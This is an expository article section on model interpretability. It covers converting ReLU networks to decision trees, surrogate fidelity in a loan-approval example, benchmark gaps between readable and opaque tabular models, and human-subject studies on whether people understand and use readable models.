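*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that every ReLU network also has an equivalent tree. A ReLU unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its total. Once we know which first-layer units are on, every total in the second layer is a weighted sum of the original features, so we can tell whether a second-layer unit is on with a question such as "is 0.4 × income − 1.3 × debt + 0.2 above zero?" Each path through the tree has one such question per hidden unit and ends at a leaf with a linear formula for the output.

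In the loan network with two hidden units, the first question is whether the number of good answers, *s*, is above 1, and the second is whether it is above 2. The output is 0 if *s* is at most 1, *s* − 1 = 1 if *s* is 2, and 1 if *s* is 3. The fourth combination is impossible because *s* can't be both at most 1 and above 2. The network approves anyone with at least two good answers, so the conversion recovers the lender's rule.

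Aytekin also converted into a tree a network with four hidden units that had learned to compute *x*² from values between −2.5 and 2.5. Each unit can double the number of leaves, so the tree has 16. Removing impossible paths, such as one that requires *x* to be both below −1.16 and at least 0.32, leaves only five. A reader can see from these five, for example, that the network computes 3.47*x* − 2.83 when *x* is above 1, so for *x* = 4 it would output about 11 instead of 16.

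With 64 hidden units, there are already about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible leaves. Conversely, Jaakkola and Lee prove in *Locally Constant Networks* that *M* units are enough to represent some trees with 2ᴹ leaves, so a small network can compactly represent an enormous tree.

Trained networks do not come close to this limit. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) counted activation regions, which are sets of inputs that turn on the same units. Each region corresponds to one possible leaf. When a network has many more units than features, the typical number is about

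(number of hidden units)ⁿ ÷ *n*!,

where *n* is the number of features. For two features and three layers of 32 units, this gives 96² ÷ 2 = 4,608 regions, while the 96 units could in theory produce 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, patterns. Hanin and Rolnick trained such a network to memorise random labels, a task that rewards having many regions, and the number rose by only a small factor.

The formula does not include depth, so a deep network typically converts to a tree no larger than that of a shallow network with the same number of units. Some deep networks have far more regions than the formula gives. The constructed network described earlier, which folds its input ten times, has 20 hidden units and 1,024 straight pieces, while the formula gives about 20. Such networks need carefully coordinated weights, which training rarely finds.

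The number of features matters much more, because it is the exponent. With 20 features, the formula gives about 2 × 10²¹ regions for the same 96 units. Aytekin suggests dropping the leaves that no training case reaches. The tree then has at most one leaf per past applicant, but it no longer matches the network on every input.

The conditions are a bigger obstacle for a reader. A path can contain 96 of them, each with its own weights for all 20 features. Such a tree is much harder to follow than one that tests a single feature at a time. Aytekin's hope that the conversion will help open the black box seems justified only for tiny networks.

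Converting a network without going through its units one by one might produce a smaller model. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a method that finds a tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods for learning one from data or from the network's outputs. The method assumes that the network computes a tree and that the tree's intermediate steps are weighted sums of the network's hidden values. Probing experiments have not settled how often trained networks meet the second condition.

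### Imitating most of the decisions

A surrogate does not have to match the original everywhere, so it can be much smaller. The name "born-again tree" originally referred to a 1996 approximate method by Leo Breiman and Nong Shang. They generated new inputs, labelled them with the ensemble's predictions and trained a single tree on the result. The ensemble can label any number of inputs, so the tree does not run out of training data as quickly. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that the tree can still grow too large to read.

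Another option is to keep a few of the forest's own rules. Rapp, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Simplifying Random Forests*, turned each path in a forest of 100 trees into a rule and scored every rule. The highest-scoring rules tend to cover the same cases, so after picking each rule, the researchers halved the weight of the cases it covered. On breast cancer data, the best 20 rules by one score, or 60 by another, were as accurate as the full set. These results are preliminary and concern accuracy, not agreement with the forest. A small set of rules can also leave some new cases uncovered, whereas in the full forest exactly 100 rules, one from each tree, apply to every case.

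Frosst and Hinton (2017) propose a different kind of tree to replace a network in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. Each question computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns it into a probability of going right. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class. Training adjusts all the weights at once, using a mixture of the true labels and the network's predicted probabilities. To classify a case, the tree uses the leaf that the case is most likely to reach, and the questions on the path to that leaf serve as the explanation.

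| Data | Tree trained on the labels alone | Tree trained with the network's help | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Letters, from numerical measurements | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |
| Connect Four positions | 78.6% | 80.6% | Not reported |

Frosst and Hinton did not report fidelity, but the accuracies imply that, on the letters, the tree agreed with the networks it imitated on at most 85.1% of the test cases.

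The trees for digits had 255 questions and 256 leaves. A path of eight questions involves 6,280 numbers, because each question has 784 weights, one per pixel, and a constant. People can view these weights as a picture, unlike the weights for a table of loan data. One such picture shows the two areas that would close a 3 to make an 8.

Vu and Watson's method makes a tree ensemble smaller but not more readable. A forest predicts a weighted average of past outcomes, giving a past case more weight the more often it shares a leaf with the new case. The method puts these weights for all pairs of training cases into a large matrix and extracts about 50 patterns that account for most of it. A small neural network learns to compute a case's value on each pattern from its features, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these values.

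At ten kilobytes, the compressed model was about a thousandth of the size of the original forest. It classified census records with 84% accuracy, compared with 85% for the forest. On bike rentals it explained only 68% of the variation, compared with 94% for the forest, though this rose to 86% when it was allowed 100 kilobytes. Vu and Watson acknowledge that it gives up the interpretability of trees. It replaces the forest's questions about named features with a network of unnamed hidden units, which can be hard to read even when it is small enough to fit on a microcontroller.

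The comparison also included FIRE, which extracts rules from a forest. With the same ten-kilobyte limit, FIRE was at most two percentage points less accurate than the forest on the seven classification datasets where it finished in time. On the seven regression datasets where it finished, it explained between 14 and 37 percentage points less of the variation than the forest. A few rules can place most cases on the correct side of a threshold without accurately predicting the underlying number.

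### When a 95% match misses the disputes

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender, whose opaque model follows the two-out-of-three rule. Most applicants have good records. Someone offers the surrogate "approve if income is steady":

| Applicants | Number | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income and at least one other good answer | 925 | Approve | Approve |
| Steady income, high debt, blemished record | 45 | Refuse | Approve |
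| No steady income, low debt, clean record | 5 | Approve | Refuse |
| No steady income and at most one other good answer | 25 | Refuse | Refuse |

The surrogate and the model disagree about 50 applicants, so the surrogate's fidelity is 95%. But the model refuses only 70 people, and the surrogate would have approved 45 of them, so it can't be used to explain those 45 refusals. If refused applicants are the ones who dispute their decisions, the surrogate disagrees with the model in 64% of the disputes.

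The same surrogate had a fidelity of 75% when all eight kinds of applicant were equally common, so the figure depends on who applies. It also has to be compared with a baseline, because a surrogate that approves everyone would reach 93% here without using any feature. Fidelity among refused applicants is much more informative for a lender who has to justify refusals, and here it is 25 out of 70, or 36%.

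Similar accuracy is weak evidence that a simplified model matches the original. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2020) list fidelity and accuracy as separate criteria, but observe that people mostly judge a simplified model by comparing its accuracy with the original's. Two models that each classify 90% of applicants correctly can disagree on up to 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different people.

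### How much accuracy readable models give up

If a readable model trained directly on the data is about as accurate as the opaque one, the lender needs no surrogate. The TabArena benchmark compares models using Elo ratings. A default random forest has 1,000 points, and a model with a 400-point lead over another should win ten out of eleven comparisons against it.

In a copy of the June 2026 ratings, Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* lists the explainable boosting machine (EBM) at 1,272, about 100 points above a random forest (1,171) and about 160 below LightGBM. LightGBM should therefore win about 72% of its comparisons with the EBM. On this evidence, a lender who uses a random forest for its accuracy would often do better with an EBM, which people can read.

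Foundation models are much further ahead. TabPFN-3 had about 1,635 points on the full benchmark, so it should beat the EBM about 89% of the time. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3's successor had 1,866 points in September.

Stacking many models does not add much. AutoGluon trains many kinds of model and stacks them in levels. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports 1,641 points for AutoGluon with four hours of training and 1,638 for its own model with default settings. AutoGluon needed about 70 times as much training time per case. When Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena in 2025, a combination of all their models beat each individual model.

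Elo ratings show how often a model wins but not by how much, so TabArena also reports improvability, the percentage by which a model's error would fall if it matched the best model on each dataset. TabPFN-3 has an improvability of 11% and TabPFN-3.5 has 7%. If the best model's error on some dataset were 100, these figures would correspond to errors of about 112 and 108. TabPFN-3.5 is still 235 Elo points ahead and should win 79% of the time, so small but consistent gains can produce large gaps in Elo.

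Readable additive models also trailed opaque ones only slightly in AUC, by 0.0014 in Krishnamoorthy's tests on real data and by 0.017 in Selbæk and Hammer's.

There is less evidence on single trees, partly because TabArena's original 16 models did not include one. In five comparisons by Elhadri and colleagues, a decision tree's F1 score was 0.01 to 0.18 lower than an ordinary network's. Optimal sparse trees would probably close part of this gap.

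TabArena tests models on randomly chosen cases, whereas a lender has to predict the behaviour of future applicants. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets, some of which test models on later cases or on groups they have not seen, such as a new hospital. Foundation models were competitive on later cases with up to 100,000 training rows. Conventional trees and networks did better on new groups and on larger datasets. According to *TabAbax*, newer foundation models have since ranked highest on the numerical prediction tasks in this collection.

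### Why a simple model often exists

Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, give a reason to expect small gaps. They consider the Rashomon set of a whole family of models, not only of trees. If this set is large and simple models are spread throughout the family, the set probably contains some simple ones.

Suppose one in every 1,000 models in a family is nearly as good as the best, and so belongs to the Rashomon set, and 10,000 models in the family are simple. The set would contain about ten simple models if they were as likely to be good as any others, but it may contain none if nearly all simple models are bad. The argument therefore depends on how likely simple models are to be good, which can't be determined from the size of the set alone.

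Measuring the Rashomon set is difficult, but Semenova and colleagues suggest an easy check. If several different training methods reach about the same accuracy, the set is probably large. A lender who sees this has good reason to look for a simple model.

The born-again trees are modest evidence for the argument. Vidal and colleagues chose datasets on which a forest of ten trees clearly beat an ordinary decision tree. On the FICO credit data, a born-again tree with 16 leaves was as accurate as the forest, so an accurate small tree existed that greedy training on the original data had not found. However, the forests were small, and a stronger model might have beaten both.

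The argument has not held for images. Frosst and Hinton's tree misclassified 3.2% of the handwritten digits, compared with 0.8% for the network, although every question in the tree used all the pixels. On small colour photographs, even the cascade forest was much less accurate than the best neural network, though it is not a simple model. A single pixel means little without its neighbours, so nearly all short rules about individual pixels classify images poorly.

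The meaning of a word also depends on its context. "Not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a rule that checks only whether it appears doesn't capture what it applies to. Some text problems are easier because a person has already chosen useful features. One spam dataset, for example, describes each email by how often certain words and characters occur. FIRE's rules classified 94% of its emails correctly, compared with 95% for the forest.

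Named features are not always enough. The letter data are numerical measurements in a table, like loan data, but the tree was still almost 15 points behind. Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to noisy problems such as lending, whereas each letter has one correct answer.

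## What people can do with each kind of model

Readable models are meant to help people, and only experiments with people can show whether they do. A loan officer who works with one of the five loan models may be able to predict its output for the applicant (yes, yes, no). The officer may also notice when the model is wrong, for example because the records still list a steady job that the applicant lost last week, and may make better decisions with the model than without it.

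Researchers often treat these three outcomes as one, but a person can do well on one and badly on another. An officer who predicts the model perfectly and always follows it repeats all of its mistakes. Overriding a yes/no model increases the number of correct decisions only if the model was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If the model judges 90 of 100 applicants correctly, and the officer reverses four wrong decisions and six right ones, the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 88.

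### Predicting the output

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) describes an early experiment in which Huysmans and colleagues gave business students decision tables, trees and rules. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured the students' accuracy, speed and confidence, and the results favoured tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. For the loan rule, such a table could have one row for each of the tree's six paths, so it would contain the same information as the tree.

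In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 online participants to work out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression or a small neural network, then to work it out again after one feature changed. The data were artificial and had two to five features. Participants given a network filled in a page of multiplications and additions for each layer. Participants did better with trees and logistic regression than with networks, and could not work through the largest networks. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports a similar result for models that control machines. People predicted a small tree's output faster and more accurately than a neural network's, and a paragraph describing the tree worked as well as a drawing of it.

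The number of visible features matters too. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation could cause differences between the groups. People predicted the model's output best when they saw the two-feature formula and worst when they saw the eight-feature one, so showing the formula helped only when it was short.

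Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, found no such advantage for readable models. They studied 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The models predicted whether a student would fail the final year of school, or whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one readable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one random forest, with or without a SHAP plot (a chart of the Shapley values for one case). Everyone also saw how important each feature was to the model overall.

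Participants predicted the output about equally well for readable models and forests, and they rated the readable models as more confusing. Bell and colleagues conclude that a black box may be as explainable as a readable model. But they grouped the tree with the linear model and combined both versions of the forest, which hides some differences. In the housing survey, people predicted the tree's output significantly better than that of the linear model or the forest without SHAP. In both surveys, people predicted neither forest version's output significantly better than the tree's.

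The experiment was also too small to rule out moderate differences. Each participant made only one prediction per model, so each survey had between 69 and 91 answers per model. Even without understanding the model, a teacher may guess that a student with poor early grades will fail.

The tree did do badly on another task, naming the feature that mattered most to the model overall. These are the answers from the housing survey:

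| Model | House grade | Living area | Size above ground | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 20 | 30 | 24 | 2 |
| Linear regression | 71 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Random forest | 45 | 12 | 2 | 13 |
| Random forest with SHAP plot | 75 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

At most 30 of the 76 people with the tree answered correctly. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the feature at the top of the tree or one near a leaf. This fails for the loan tree, where income is at the top although all three features count equally in the rule. A tree diagram shows the order of the questions, which helps people follow one decision but is a poor guide to how much each feature matters overall.

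### Spotting errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people noticed a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the error |
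|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before they saw the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The researchers suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, participants had also just predicted the model's output, and those who understood the formula had a high number in mind when they gave their own estimate. The fourth experiment did not ask for that prediction, and the formula still did harm unless a warning drew attention to the odd layout.

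The formula did help the researchers, though, because they could see its large weight on bathrooms and design the unusual apartments around it. That would have been much harder with a black box. A readable model can help someone who inspects it in advance find its weak points, even if it does not help a busy person notice them in a particular case.

### Making better decisions

On ordinary apartments, people who had a model estimated prices more accurately than people who had none, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. People did not follow the short visible formula more closely than the eight-feature black box, although in the first experiment they rated their confidence in the short formula's predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. People who saw the long visible formula made the worst estimates.

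In a more realistic setting, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, for *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. The cases came from five datasets about fraud, credit and other risks, and the models were logistic regression and boosted trees. For each case, participants saw a risk score, sometimes with a chart of Shapley values, and decided whether there was a risk. The researchers tried eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in unknown features.

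None of the versions made people significantly more accurate than the score alone. Three raised the odds that people reported higher confidence by about 50% to 60%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. People were also much less likely to decide correctly when the model's score was far from the truth. The analysis compared explanations and adjusted for the type of model, so it does not show whether people did better with logistic regression than with boosted trees.

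Explanations can improve decisions in some settings, as they did for the radiologists in the experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite. There is good evidence that an accurate model can help people decide, but in these experiments a readable one did not help them more.

### Size as a stand-in for understanding

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model's size as a stand-in for how well people understand it. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested this for decision trees in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They wrote 98 questions about trees with at most 11 leaves. Fifty-two students and specialists answered all of them, and another 17 answered only those that asked them to classify a case.

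When respondents rated how hard 11 trees were to understand, the average rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves but at only 0.57 with the depth of the tree. People's performance depended more on how far down the tree they had to read to answer a question. In the classification task, a longer path significantly raised the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons. Extra leaves also slowed people, but mainly on harder questions.

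These results fit the difference between global and local explanations, since the number of leaves tracks how hard the whole tree seems and the path length tracks the work needed for one case. Both measures come from trees with no more than 11 leaves, so neither is supported for a tree as enormous as the one for the 21-feature loan rule. If they did hold at that size, that tree would be hopeless to understand as a whole but manageable for a single case.

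A tree's size also doesn't reflect how it is presented. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means that one is much easier to understand. On average, people rated a tree with four leaves 1.92 points easier than one with ten, meaningful names 1.54 points easier than random ones, and a drawing 2.31 points easier than plain text. But in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), where 231 people saw a decision tree's rules in different formats, those with little computer science experience predicted the tree's behaviour better from a specially worded text than from the tree diagram or a program.

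Slack and colleagues proposed comparing different kinds of model by the number of elementary operations needed to process one input. A path of five questions took 17 operations and a path of ten took 32. As the count rose, people became slower and less accurate. This count is a better measure for people than opaque serial depth, because a person cannot do many operations at once. The small network with nine serial steps in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example needs 47 operations: 24 multiplications, 15 additions and eight uses of ReLU.

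The effect of complexity depends on its kind. Slack and colleagues cite six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in total, in which more complex sets of rules made people slower but not significantly less accurate. In another study, Lage and colleagues found that the best proxy for a tree's readability, such as its number of nodes or average path length, varied from one dataset to another.

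Proxy measures of explanation quality have done worse. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no sign that attributions seemed clearer to people when they concentrated on a few features, although researchers often assume that such attributions are easier to understand. These attributions were also associated with lower confidence. The version that compared each case with a baseline of zeros did best on a deletion test but had the lowest odds of a "clear" rating.

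### Small models, lay participants and artificial tasks

The models in these experiments are much smaller than those that companies use. Slack and colleagues accept this and describe their tasks as a minimum requirement, meaning that nobody should call a model interpretable in this sense if people cannot work out its output. People who cannot run a small network by hand will not manage a large one, but success with a tree of ten leaves is no evidence that people could work out the output of a forest of 500 trees.

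Many of the participants were also lay people or students. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose lay people because many people who use models or are affected by them are not experts. But when Piltaver and colleagues asked people to find something unusual in a tree, such as a bird that does not fly, data-mining experts got 89% right and students 64%. Experiments with students alone may therefore underestimate what experts can do. In the fraud experiment, however, professional analysts were not significantly more accurate than the other participants.

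The tasks are also artificial. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had nothing at stake, since no teacher was deciding about a real student. Some people also misunderstood the question about the most important feature and named the one that mattered most for the particular student or house they were shown.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) defends predicting an AI's output as a minimal test of an explanation, though it concedes that success at this does not necessarily lead to better decisions with the AI. Slack and colleagues give a practical reason for making such predictions. A defence lawyer may want to check that a program calculated a client's risk score correctly, and to argue about how a small change in the facts would alter the score.

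Newer experiments often vary the explanation or the interface and keep the model fixed. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people inferred a decision tree's moves in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, but the experiment included no other type of model. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a comparison of a conversational assistant with a dashboard, both using the same decision tree. No experiment yet seems to have had the same people use a tree, an ensemble with SHAP plots and a neural network.

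Nobody seems to have tested explanations of stacked models on people either. Garouani and colleagues call a stack a "nested black-box structure" and worry about users' trust, but their tests measure accuracy. *StackGenVis* (2020) presents a visual tool for building stacks, which is a different task from understanding a stack's decision. The chain of three credit models would make a good test. Researchers could show some refused applicants only the fraud and credit scores, show others the attributions to the original features, and then ask both groups what change would get them the loan.
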